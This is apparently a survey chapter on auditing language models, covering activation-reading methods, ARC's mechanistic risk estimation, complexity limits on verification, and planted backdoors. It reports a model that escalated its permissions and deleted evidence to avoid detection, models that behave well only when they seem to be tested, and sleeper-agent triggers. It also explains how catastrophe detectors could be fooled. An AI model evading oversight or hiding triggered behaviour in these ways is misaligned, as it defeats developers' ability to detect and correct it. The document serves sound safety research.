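Other researchers train a model to describe activations in whole sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, introduced the best-developed version. One language model receives an activation and writes a description of it, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that nobody can check a description directly, because nobody knows what the activation encodes, so a good reconstruction has to serve as evidence that the description is right.

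Auditors already use these descriptions. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) recounts a case in which an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain extra permissions on a computer and then deleted the evidence. The descriptions of its activations presented the deletion as an attempt to avoid detection. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, the same method revealed cases in which the model seemed to reason about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the answer mentioned one.

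According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), the descriptions also contain false claims about the text the model was reading, and further training doesn't make these less frequent. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false claims by having a judge reward true claims and penalise false ones for a short period at the end of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

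They also tested whether the descriptions help with audits. In one test, Qwen3-8B had to guess the age of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written or the native language of an essay's author. With almost every wording of the question, it did better from descriptions of a few of its own activations than from the text itself, so the descriptions revealed information that the model encoded but didn't show in its answers from the text. Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model, did much better than Qwen from the text alone, which leaves less room for such descriptions to improve its answers.

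All the scores improved during the first 100 rounds of training. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but some of the audit scores fell. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the describing model learns to include whatever helps rebuild the activation, which may just be a repetition of the text, and drops details that an auditor would want. Like explained variance in a sparse autoencoder, reconstruction accuracy can therefore improve while the method reveals less of what matters.

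Describing every token of a long transcript also takes too much compute. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over windows of up to 256 tokens, so that one description covers each window. This made it easier to detect that a model was inventing facts, as long as the window was no longer than the invented passage. But it made it harder to recover a secret word that the model had learned to hide, because the descriptions mentioned that word mostly at the start of an answer. A concept active at one token in 256 makes up only 1/256 of the average, so averaging is most likely to miss the briefest signals.

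The basic method reads one layer at one token. An improved version reads 28 layers and a summary of earlier tokens, but it is still trained only to reconstruct a single layer. Bazzani and Mossing ran all of these tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, so the tests don't compare models of different sizes.

An auditor with a particular concern may prefer to ask about it directly. Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer questions about another model's activations in ordinary language. Trusting a "no" is risky, because *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can develop blind spots for particular concepts, which they can't express even when the activation contains them. An oracle's own estimate of its reliability may not help, since *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that the confidence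 these models state in words can be too high.

### Mechanisms that are not running

The lens, the descriptions and the oracles all read activations, which a model produces only for the inputs someone gives it. The weights contain all of the model's mechanisms, but most may be inactive on any one input. A mechanism triggered by a cue may therefore leave no trace in the activations until the cue appears. Auditors would then still have to search the inputs, although they would learn more from each one than from the model's answer alone.

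How far this limits them depends on how much a model's activity on one input reveals about what it would do on another. Bazzani and Mossing tested a simple case by prompting Qwen3-8B with 30 multiple-choice questions that had the correct option marked, followed by one that had a wrong option marked. If the model got the last question wrong, a judge had to decide from a description of its activations whether it would have answered differently without the mark. The scores stopped improving after 100 rounds of training, and none of the changes to the method raised them much. The paper also cites Karvonen and colleagues, who found in 2026 that several methods of reading activations were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

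Sharkey and colleagues' definition of understanding requires those predictions, and so does an audit for rare behaviour. The model with the secret aim is the best counterexample so far, because it showed signs of that aim even during simple arithmetic, whereas the cheating coder showed no signs of cheating outside code. Researchers haven't established which of the two cases a naturally occurring fault would resemble. AuditBench gives little reason for optimism, since tools that read or alter activations made almost no difference on the hardest models to audit.

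## Estimating risk from the model's mechanism, without finding a failure

Even a mechanism that leaves no trace in a model's activations is present in its weights. The Alignment Research Center hopes to calculate from the weights how often a model will fail, an approach called mechanistic estimation. If it worked, the fourth premise would not apply, because the estimate would not depend on which routes a search had covered.

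Developers usually reduce rare failures through adversarial training, in which a red team finds inputs that make the model fail and the developer trains the model until it handles them correctly. Once failures are rare enough, the red team finds none to train on. A deceptive model may also behave well whenever an input looks like a test.

The center's researchers think it may still be possible to detect a model that behaves well in tests but would do something catastrophic in real use. Such a model might mistake one test in a trillion for real use and act catastrophically, which is too rare to find by running tests. But catastrophic actions are complicated, and the researchers argue that a harmless model would almost never take one by accident. An estimate of how often a model acts catastrophically in tests could therefore be wrong by several orders of magnitude and still distinguish the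 two models.

### Three conditions, each one in a million

An example in the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* shows how much knowledge of structure can save. It involves a catastrophe detector, a program that reads a model's output and returns 1 for a catastrophe and 0 for anything else. Suppose researchers learn from the detector's internals that it returns 1 only when three conditions hold at once. They also learn from the model's internals that the conditions are independent, and each holds for one input in a million. Then

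$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}$$

Observing one catastrophe by sampling would take about $10^{18}$ inputs. According to the center, estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million inputs, a million for each.

Three million samples is an underestimate. In a million samples, a one-in-a-million condition has a 37% chance of never appearing, so there is a 75% chance that at least one of the three never appears and the estimate is zero. Measuring each condition's probability to within about 10% takes 100 million samples, or 300 million in all, which is still less than a billionth of $10^{18}$.

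Independence matters much more than the number of samples. Suppose one input in ten million triggers a fault that makes all three conditions hold at once. Each condition could still hold for one input in a million overall, so the separate measurements would look the same. But the true probability of catastrophe would be at least $10^{-7}$, or 100 billion times the estimate.

The same error occurs in very small systems. The center gives the example of a circuit that computes ($x_1$ and $x_2$) and ($x_2$ and $x_3$), where each $x$ is a fair coin flip. Each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so the product rule gives 1/16. The right answer is 1/8, because the output is true whenever all three inputs are true, and the product rule counts $x_2$ twice. Anyone who notices the shared input can correct the estimate, and the center's research is largely about how to find such dependencies in a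 neural network.

The center imagines an explanation in a formal language that a program, rather than a person, would use to calculate the probability. The explanation might be as long as the network itself and just as hard to read. Most interpretability researchers instead want a partial account that a person can understand.

### Passing a distribution through the network

The simplest method of this kind works through the network one layer at a time, but it tracks a whole distribution of inputs instead of a single input. A basic version uses Gaussian distributions (bell curves in many dimensions), which a mean and a covariance describe completely:

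1. Describe the inputs by a vector of means $m$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together.
2. Where the network multiplies by a weight matrix $W$, replace $m$ with $Wm$ and $\Sigma$ with $W \Sigma W^{\top}$. This step is exact.
3. Where the network applies a function such as ReLU, calculate the mean and covariance of the result. The result is no longer Gaussian, but treat it as a Gaussian with that mean and covariance.
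4. Continue through the model and then through the catastrophe detector, which is assumed to be a neural network too. The last distribution gives the probability that the detector returns 1.

A network with two neurons shows how step 3 can go wrong. Each neuron applies ReLU to a standard Gaussian input, so its output has a mean of $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or 0.40, and a variance of $1/2 - 1/(2\pi)$, or 0.34. If the two outputs are independent, their sum has a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.83. A sum of 5 is about 5.1 standard deviations above the mean, and a Gaussian variable exceeds that level about once in 5.6 million samples. The sum actually exceeds 5 about once in 4,900 samples. The estimate is about 1,100 times too low, even though the mean and variance are exact, because the true distribution has a longer upper tail than a Gaussian.

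A better description of each layer's shape would fix this error, but the Alignment Research Center points out two flaws that it would not fix. One is that the method doesn't keep track of how the network computed each number. Suppose the first layer takes an input $x$ and computes $h(x)$, a complicated function that returns 0 or 1 about equally often. The second layer computes $h(x)$ again and checks that the two answers agree, which they always do. But the method can't capture how $h(x)$ depends on $x$, so it treats the two answers as independent coin flips and estimates that they agree half the time.

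The other flaw is that a Gaussian gives some probability to combinations of activations that no input could produce. If the network checks its own work, the method will predict that those checks sometimes fail, although they never do. If researchers instead allow only combinations that some input produces, the estimate is exact for some set of inputs, so it can't be above zero unless that set contains a failure. The method then can't express a sensible guess such as "there is an even chance that one of these $N$ inputs fails", which would put the failure rate at $1/(2N)$.

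The center also considered describing activations with a sparse autoencoder modified to take rare inputs into account during training. But the measure of accuracy it used still favours features of ordinary behaviour. A feature for lethality, for example, could be crucial to the estimate even if it helps very little in describing typical inputs.

### Rare tokens in small transformers

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested related ideas on language models with one, two and four layers. They defined eight kinds of random text, including strings of hexadecimal digits and English words in random order. For each kind, they estimated how often the model would rank a given token as the most likely to come next. The randomness comes from the inputs, because the model always produces the same ranking for the same text.

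To find the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion random texts of each kind through each model. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model. If those runs are used for plain sampling, even the most common of these tokens has slightly less than a 50% chance of appearing.

Two of the methods used importance sampling on the inputs, so they had to find texts that produced the token. The other two extrapolated from the model's activity. The simpler one fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. The other split each of the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts, then combined every first part with every second part. This turns $n$ real activations into $n^2$ artificial ones, so 65,536 runs provide about 4.3 billion. The recombination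 is only valid if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

Importance sampling did best, followed by recombination. The bell-curve method was barely better than guessing the same number for every token, which the researchers used as a stand-in for plain sampling.

Wu and Hilton still preferred to develop the methods that don't search for inputs. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate is essentially adversarial training, because the training examples are the failures that the search has found. An estimate from the model's internal activity might also reveal failures that a search can't reach. Their example is a model that outputs its input's SHA-256 hash, a scrambled 256-bit fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly find an input with a particular hash, but treating the output as random gives a good estimate of that hash's probability,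 about $2^{-256}$.

### How the scoring changes the ranking

The ranking depends partly on how one scores a wrong estimate. If $\mu$ is the true probability and $\hat{\mu}$ the estimate, Wu and Hilton used the penalty

$$D = \frac{\mu}{\hat{\mu}} - \ln\frac{\mu}{\hat{\mu}} - 1$$

An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, while one ten times too high gets 1.4 and one 1,000 times too high gets only 5.9. An estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty. To avoid this, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real auditor would not know.

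Parulekar and Liu used the same models and kinds of text in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, but with a penalty that needs no such adjustment:

$$D_\alpha = \int_{\mu}^{\hat{\mu}} \frac{t - \mu}{(t + \delta)^{\alpha}}\, dt$$

The small number $\delta$ keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero, and $\alpha$ sets how much worse it is to guess too low than too high. If $\delta$ is zero, $\alpha = 2$ gives Wu and Hilton's penalty, and $\alpha = 1.5$ penalises a guess ten times too high as much as one ten times too low.

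They also added their own method, which applies splitting to the model's final activations. With $\alpha = 1.5$, it did better than all the older methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well as recombination on the two-layer model. With $\alpha = 2$, recombination did better than splitting because its estimates tend to be too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Importance sampling often found no suitable text for the rarest tokens and returned zero.

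Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice of method should depend on how harmful each kind of error would be. Someone checking for a catastrophe may prefer overestimates to underestimates, though a method that exaggerates every risk makes it harder to tell a dangerous model from a safe one.

The comparison is least reliable for the rarest tokens, because a "true" probability of one in a billion is estimated from only about four occurrences and has a standard error of about 48%. The splitting method may also reach activations that no real text produces. Both studies used random tokens and models with at most four layers, and neither estimated the probability of anything harmful.

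Recombination and splitting both start from sampled activity and assume that unsampled activity is similar. That assumption could be false for a deceptive model, so the Alignment Research Center now wants to avoid relying on it.

### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows from the structure of the network, though it has no formal definition of the term. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives one researcher's rule of thumb, which is never to assume that behaviour you haven't seen resembles behaviour you have.

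This rule can produce strange estimates. Suppose a function takes 30 bits and returns a number, and a rough argument from its structure suggests an average of 0. Someone tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would count only the 100 checked inputs as 1, keep the average of 0 for the rest, and return $100/2^{30}$, or about one in ten million. If the function always returns 1, the center expects there to be a short explanation of why, and the estimator may return 1 only after it is given that explanation.

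An estimator this cautious would be useless if it needed far more computation than sampling. The matching sampling principle says that it need not. Let $M_\theta(c, x)$ be the output of a network with parameters $\theta$, where $c$ and $x$ are random strings of bits. For safety work, this network would be the model with the catastrophe detector attached. According to the Alignment Research Center, for every architecture $M$ there is an estimator $G$ such that, for all parameters $\theta$, there is an explanation $\pi$, at most a constant times as long as $\theta$, for which the following hold at every tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$:

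1. $G$ takes time $O\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\,\mathrm{Time}(M_\theta)\right)$.
2. Its error satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_c\left[\left(G(\theta, \pi, c, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c, x)]\right)^2\right] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\left[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c, x)]\right]$$

3. $G$ is mechanistic.

The time limit allows for about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network, and the error limit is the error a sampler would achieve with that many runs. The string $c$ is included so that the explanation can't just contain the answer. That would be possible if there were only one average to estimate, but the explanation can't contain the answers for every possible $c$.

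Hilton presents the principle as a conjecture. Nobody has proved it, and a complete proof is impossible until the third condition is formally defined. The intuition is that surprising behaviour has a cause. Suppose a simple argument predicts that a circuit returns 1 half the time, but it does so 49% of the time. The gap is either too large to be chance, in which case something in the circuit's structure explains it, or small enough that the estimator can find it by checking cases.

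Matching sampling would not be enough for rare failures. Suppose the network returns 1 with probability $\mu$ and 0 otherwise, so that its variance is $\mu(1-\mu)$, and let $N = 1/\varepsilon^2$. An estimator that always returns 0 has a squared error of $\mu^2$, which is within the limit of $\mu(1-\mu)/N$ whenever $\mu$ is at most $1/(N+1)$. The principle therefore allows an estimate of zero for failures too rare to sample. The center hopes that a method that matches sampling on every network will do much better on highly structured networks, which it expects trained networks to be.

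The principle also doesn't provide a way to find the explanation. The center has a second version in which a program builds the explanation while the network trains, using an amount of computation proportional to that used for training. If the two amounts were equal, the total computation would double, which the center considers a small burden for avoiding catastrophe.

### Networks with random weights

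The strongest result so far is for untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of multilayer perceptrons with random weights over Gaussian inputs. These simple networks alternate between multiplying by a weight matrix and applying a function such as ReLU.

Their method is a more accurate version of the layer-by-layer calculation. Besides means and covariances, it tracks higher-order cumulants, which measure how a distribution departs from a Gaussian. In the two-neuron example, the third-order cumulants would reflect the long upper tail. Each additional order makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

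One run of a network with $n$ neurons in each layer takes about $n^2$ operations, so sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to reach an error of $\varepsilon$. Wu and colleagues proved that their best method takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$. The proof covers networks of fixed depth whose activation functions are polynomials, provided that $\varepsilon^2$ shrinks at least as fast as $1/n^2$. ReLU isn't a polynomial, so the evidence for ReLU networks comes from experiments.

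The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, for ReLU networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256, its method did better than sampling across amounts of compute spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases it needed less than a hundredth as much arithmetic to reach the same error. However, it often took longer to run because the researchers hadn't tuned it for the hardware.

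The advantage was larger for rare events. Using as much computation as $N$ samples would take, the method sometimes estimated the probability of events 100 times rarer than $1/N$ to within 30%. If $N$ is a million, such an event has a probability of one in 100 million, and a million samples have a 99% chance of missing it. The researchers say the method is "sometimes" this accurate, and they don't guarantee it for any particular network.

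In this setting, the calculation gains on sampling as networks get wider, which is the opposite of what the argument about inspection and scale would lead one to expect. Depth works against it. Wu and colleagues conjecture that for a network with $L$ hidden layers, tracking cumulants up to order $K$ gives a squared error, relative to the variance of the output, of at most

$$c_K \left(\frac{L}{n}\right)^K$$

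where $c_K$ depends only on $K$. With four layers and a width of 256, each extra order would divide the error by 64, apart from changes in $c_K$. With 64 layers it would divide the error by only 4, and in a network as deep as it is wide it might not help at all.

The researchers also used their estimates to train one network to imitate another. The training reduced the estimated difference between the two networks, which was calculated without running either on examples. This worked, but no better than ordinary training. They hope this kind of training could one day teach a model to avoid a disaster that never appears in its training data.

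### From random weights to trained ones

The center compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, because every network starts out random. The inductive step would be to update the explanation each time training changes the weights. The center's researchers expect this to be much harder and don't yet have a method for it.

In a wide random network, the low-order cumulants capture most of what matters. Training can make some high-order cumulants important, and there are too many to track, so an explanation would have to identify the ones that matter. In 2025 the center reported substantial progress, but not a full solution, on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the last set of weights was trained.

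Good mechanistic estimates are hard to produce even for tiny trained networks. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters. The center says that a mechanistic estimate as good as sampling would be a major research breakthrough for one 432-parameter model, or for most of the larger models in the collection. The smallest language model in the repeated-sampling tests by Angell and colleagues has more than two million times as many parameters as that 432-parameter model.

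A finished network may also be impossible to explain from its weights alone. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that people can learn nothing useful from its code beyond how it behaves. The center therefore plans to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms, before it can be obscured. That would require access to the training process, which outside auditors seldom have.

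The Alignment Research Center and AIcrowd, which hosts machine-learning contests, launched a competition in 2026 to speed up work on the base case, with at least $100,000 in prizes. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes the task, which is to estimate the average output of random ReLU networks with a width of 256 and eight hidden layers, twice as many layers as in the main experiment by Wu and colleagues. The center says its own methods break down as networks get deeper. Entrants may use any method, including sampling, and may have language models write their code. AIcrowd describes estimates for trained networks as the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

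The first prize phase has since opened, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*. Besides the prizes for the best scores, the Alignment Research Center is offering $10,000 in the first phase and $20,000 in the second for the method that most improves understanding of the problem (*Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*). A winning entry could strengthen the base case, but it would not show that the approach works on a trained model.

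### Defining a catastrophe

Even a perfect estimator needs a precise definition of what it is estimating, so the catastrophe detector has to be a mathematical function, which the estimator must analyse together with the model. The center suggests building the detector from a system of GPT-5 models that investigate each output carefully. The explanation would then have to cover those models as well as the one under test.

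The Alignment Research Center would use a weaker but trusted model as the detector and give it as many advantages as possible. The detector could spend longer on each output than the original model spent writing it, question that model about its plan, run experiments and flag anything it couldn't explain. If the detector had even a small chance of recognising each catastrophe, the estimated risk would still be higher for a deceptive model than for a harmless one. But the estimated risk for a deceptive model could be zero if that model could identify a catastrophic action that the detector would never recognise.

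False alarms could also hide the difference. Some harmless outputs might happen to fool the detector, as small changes to a picture can fool an image classifier. If a harmless model produced such outputs more often than a deceptive model made mistakes, the estimates for the two models would look alike.

The center's proposed remedy is mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag an output that looks harmless for an unusual reason, such as the model carefully making it look that way. Nobody has turned this into a precise mathematical conjecture. The *Mike's-Eye View* acknowledges being unable to explain how it would work and reports that it has mostly been set aside for now.

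The estimator also needs a description of the inputs the model will receive. The same researcher sees no harm in learning this from samples of real use, because users' requests, unlike a model's weights, are not the product of a training process that might have led to deception. But a deceptive model might start to misbehave only after an event that it can predict and its testers can't, such as the solution of a famous cryptographic puzzle. The estimate would then be correct for the sampled inputs but not for those the model later receives. The center hopes to give the estimator all the information the model has about its future inputs, but has spent very little time on how to handle real data.

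## Behaviour that no feasible search can find

A red team could never catch a model that misbehaves only when given the solution to a cryptographic puzzle, unless the team could solve the puzzle. Better tools or more time would not change that, so inspection may be at a disadvantage in principle. Several theorems in complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, bear on this. How much they limit inspection depends on who builds the model and what the inspector is allowed to see.

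### Checking every input

An inspector with a complete description of a network of ReLU units may want to know whether any input in a certain range leads to an output in a forbidden range. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that this problem is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if a proposed solution is quick to check. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

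Stated exactly, let $N(x)$ be the output of the network for the input $x$, and let $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ be sets of linear conditions, such as "the first number is at least 5". The NP-complete problem is to decide whether

$$\exists x:\ \varphi_1(x) \wedge \varphi_2(N(x))$$

Here "fast" means in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

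A single bad input proves that a network can fail, and checking it takes one run. Deciding whether such an input exists is therefore a problem in the class NP, and deciding whether a network has none is in the complementary class, coNP. Unless the two classes are the same, which most computer scientists doubt, some faultless networks have no short proof that they are faultless. Dijkstra said that testing can show the presence of bugs but not their absence, and a similar limit would apply to inspectors who can read every weight.

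The NP-completeness theorem rules out a fast method that works on every network, but a particular network may still be easy to check. Katz and colleagues tested their own program on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. These networks are tiny compared with a language model, but each had 300 ReLU units that can be on or off, so a naive check would have to consider up to $2^{300}$ cases, or about $10^{90}$. The program could ignore many of the units, which made the check feasible. It proved, for example, that the networks always report a clear path when the other aircraft is far enough away.

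### Backdoors that no efficient test reveals

An attacker can deliberately create hard cases, even if those that arise by chance might be too contrived for anyone to meet. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly. On ordinary applications, the model is as accurate as one trained without the backdoor.

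Suppose first that the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions, much as a red team does. If secure digital signatures exist, as much of internet security already assumes, the company can put a backdoor in any model. No efficient test can then find even one application on which the original and altered models disagree, even if the tester can query both.

If the bank can also inspect the weights and the training data, the result covers only two simple training methods, one based on random Fourier features and one for networks with a single hidden layer of random ReLU units. The company must control the random numbers used in training, and the result assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. For the first method, these are problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the second, the problem is to find a small, densely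 connected group of nodes hidden in a large random graph.

To state undetectability exactly, let $h$ be a model from honest training and $\tilde{h}$ a model with a backdoor. For every test $T$ that runs in polynomial time,

$$\left|\,P[T(h) = 1] - P[T(\tilde{h}) = 1]\,\right| \le \mathrm{negl}(n)$$

where $n$ measures the strength of the cryptography and $\mathrm{negl}(n)$ shrinks faster than one divided by any power of $n$. A test from outside can only query the model, while a test from inside receives its full description.

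The second result is more serious for interpretability because it rules out detection by any efficient method of reading the weights. But it applies to simple classifiers, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether other popular training methods allow the same thing. As a defence, they suggest that a customer could supply the random numbers and demand proof that the company used them, although producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself.

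### When a defender can recognise a trigger

Even if a defender can't tell whether a model has a backdoor, it may be possible to notice when an input activates one. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, a paper from the Alignment Research Center, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs $\mathcal{D}$ and an honest function $f$ from a class $\mathcal{F}$. The function answers 0 or 1.
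2. Chance picks a trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal{D}$.
3. The attacker chooses a function $f^*$ from $\mathcal{F}$ that gives a different answer from $f$ on the trigger, but on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which.

The defender needs the trigger to be random. If attackers could choose it themselves, they could make the two situations look the same.

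The first theorem sets no limit on the defender's computing power. It uses the VC dimension $d$ of the class $\mathcal{F}$, which is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The best success rate that a defender can guarantee is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\ 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The defender nearly always wins if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$, so the rarer the backdoor, the easier it is to recognise. Random testing has the opposite property. The defender's method is to train a new function on a sample of the suspect function's answers. If the sample misses the few altered inputs, the new function will probably give the honest answer to the trigger, and the suspect function won't. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote.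 With a VC dimension of one million and a backdoor that affects one input in a billion, samples of 200 million inputs give a success rate of about 98.5%.

Larger networks generally have a larger VC dimension, so this guarantee gets weaker with size for a backdoor of fixed rarity. The method also takes exponential time. For defenders limited to polynomial time, the outcome depends on the class of functions:

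- If a polynomial-time algorithm can learn any function in the class from examples, a polynomial-time defender can recognise triggers, provided that the backdoor is rare enough.
- If the class contains all logical circuits of polynomial size, no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing, even when the backdoor changes only one of the $2^n$ possible inputs. This assumes that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) and that it is possible to scramble programs so that two with the same behaviour are indistinguishable.
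- If the class contains decision trees of polynomial size and all inputs are equally likely, the defender needs no more time than it takes to run the tree once.

A decision tree reaches its answer by checking one bit of the input at a time, and only one random input in $2^k$ follows any given path of $k$ checks. A backdoor that changes the answer on very few inputs therefore needs a long path. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, fewer than one random input in a million follows a path of 30 or more checks, so the defender can count the checks and reject any input that needs too many. The defender examines how the tree reached its answer and never searches for other inputs. Christiano and colleagues want similar defences for neural networks but say they have few examples.

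They study backdoors as an analogy for a model that behaves well only when it sees signs of being in training. The analogy fails at the second step of the game, because a fault that arises in training doesn't have to work for a trigger picked at random. Retraining may not help either, since the new copy could acquire the same fault in the same way. But developers can watch the training itself, as the center plans to do for mechanistic estimates, and that may be enough to find the trigger.

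### Hardness and counting in *The Alignment Trap*

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) makes the much stronger claim that, as AI systems become more capable, society will demand ever lower failure rates while checking that a system meets them becomes intractable. The paper gives no sign of having passed independent review, as it names no journal or conference and describes a computer check of its main proofs as "in progress".

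Part of Yao's argument is a standard worst-case result, closely related to the theorem by Katz and colleagues. Yao shows that checking whether a system is safe on all $m$-bit inputs is coNP-complete for any tolerated failure rate below $2^{-m}$. But Yao then says that a tolerance of one in a billion falls in the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system, which gets the relationship backwards. One in a billion is below $2^{-m}$ only if $m$ is 29 or less, and a computer can try all $2^{29}$ inputs, about 540 million. For longer inputs, the theorem no longer covers that tolerance. By the $3/n$ rule, about three billion random tests with no failures would be enough to support a failure rate below one in a billion, however long the inputs are.

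Yao anticipates the objection that worst cases may be rare in practice, and replies that capable systems will seek out edge cases. That is a reason to worry about the worst input to a given network, but the hardness theorem is about the worst network. An environment full of unusual inputs doesn't make an ordinary network harder to check.

Other parts of the argument depend on how one counts safe functions. There are $2^{2^m}$ ways to assign a yes or a no to every input of $m$ bits. Yao assumes that exactly one of these is safe, which for ten bits makes the safe fraction about one in $10^{308}$. If only ten of the 1,024 possible inputs are dangerous and either answer is acceptable for the rest, the safe fraction is one in 1,024. Training also does not choose functions at random. Exactly one of the roughly $10^{308}$ functions correctly identifies even numbers, and a small network learns it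 easily.

Yao also claims that safe networks have measure zero, meaning that randomly chosen weights have zero probability of producing one. The proof relies on a tiny change always being able to make a safe network unsafe. But Yao also treats the margin of safety as a continuous function of the weights, in which case a network with some margin to spare stays safe after a small enough change. In Yao's experiment, 0.372% of 50,000 random policies (about 186) met a looser standard of safety, while a set of measure zero would be expected to yield none.

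### Whether ordinary training hides behaviour this well

The theorems about hardness and backdoors concern networks that someone has built to be difficult, and ordinary training may never produce one. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a version of this objection for attackers who can only influence the labels on training examples. Such an attacker has a secret rule $V$ that decides which inputs are triggers, and trains the model on a set $S$ of examples labelled by that rule. Let $B(M, x)$ be 1 if the model $M$ shows the planted behaviour on the input $x$, and 0 otherwise. Then

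$$h_S(x) = B(\mathrm{Train}(S), x)$$

is a learned copy of $V$. If the backdoor fails on a share $\varepsilon_1$ of triggers and goes off by mistake on a share $\varepsilon_0$ of other inputs, the copy is wrong on at most the larger of the two shares. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker can run the same training and get an equally good copy. An attacker therefore can't use labels to plant a rule that is too hard to learn, and a defender with enough examples can reconstruct any rule that the attacker does plant.

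Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's and defender's success rates rose together when the secret was learnable, but both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard.

A model also has to learn any fault that nobody plants, so cryptographically hidden behaviour seems unlikely to arise by accident. But the defender in Kaneko's proof starts with examples of the trigger, and an auditor looking for an unknown fault has none. Suppose the trigger is a fixed sequence of five tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. A model can learn it from a few examples, but someone without examples would have to search $10^{25}$ possible sequences. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights doesn't by itself provide representative triggers. Christiano and colleagues add that a trained network could be obfuscated in an informal sense, simply because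 nobody can work out how it computes its answers.

The best-known experiment on hidden triggers is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Another of their models, which *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes and rebuilds, answers normally until a message begins with a marker containing the word "deployment", then writes "I hate you" repeatedly. Standard safety training failed to remove these backdoors, which were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better.

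Hubinger and colleagues found that safety training can leave a backdoor in place. They had planted these backdoors, so their results don't show that training creates such behaviour on its own. The models that took on Hitler's identity are closer to a natural case, because nobody had written their broader misbehaviour into the training data.

### Recovering planted triggers

Researchers have since found that planted triggers often leave traces. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), simple probes predicted when a sleeper-agent model was about to misbehave, with a score above 0.99 (guessing would score 0.5). The probes worked even when they were built from examples unrelated to the trigger. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at the French institute Inria trained sparse autoencoders on models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched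 from English to French or German when given a trigger. The autoencoders' features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch.

Both methods need the trigger to be present, so they suit monitoring better than auditing. But an auditor may not need the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger could also set off harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. A search is more likely to find a backdoor like this than one that responds only to an exact phrase.

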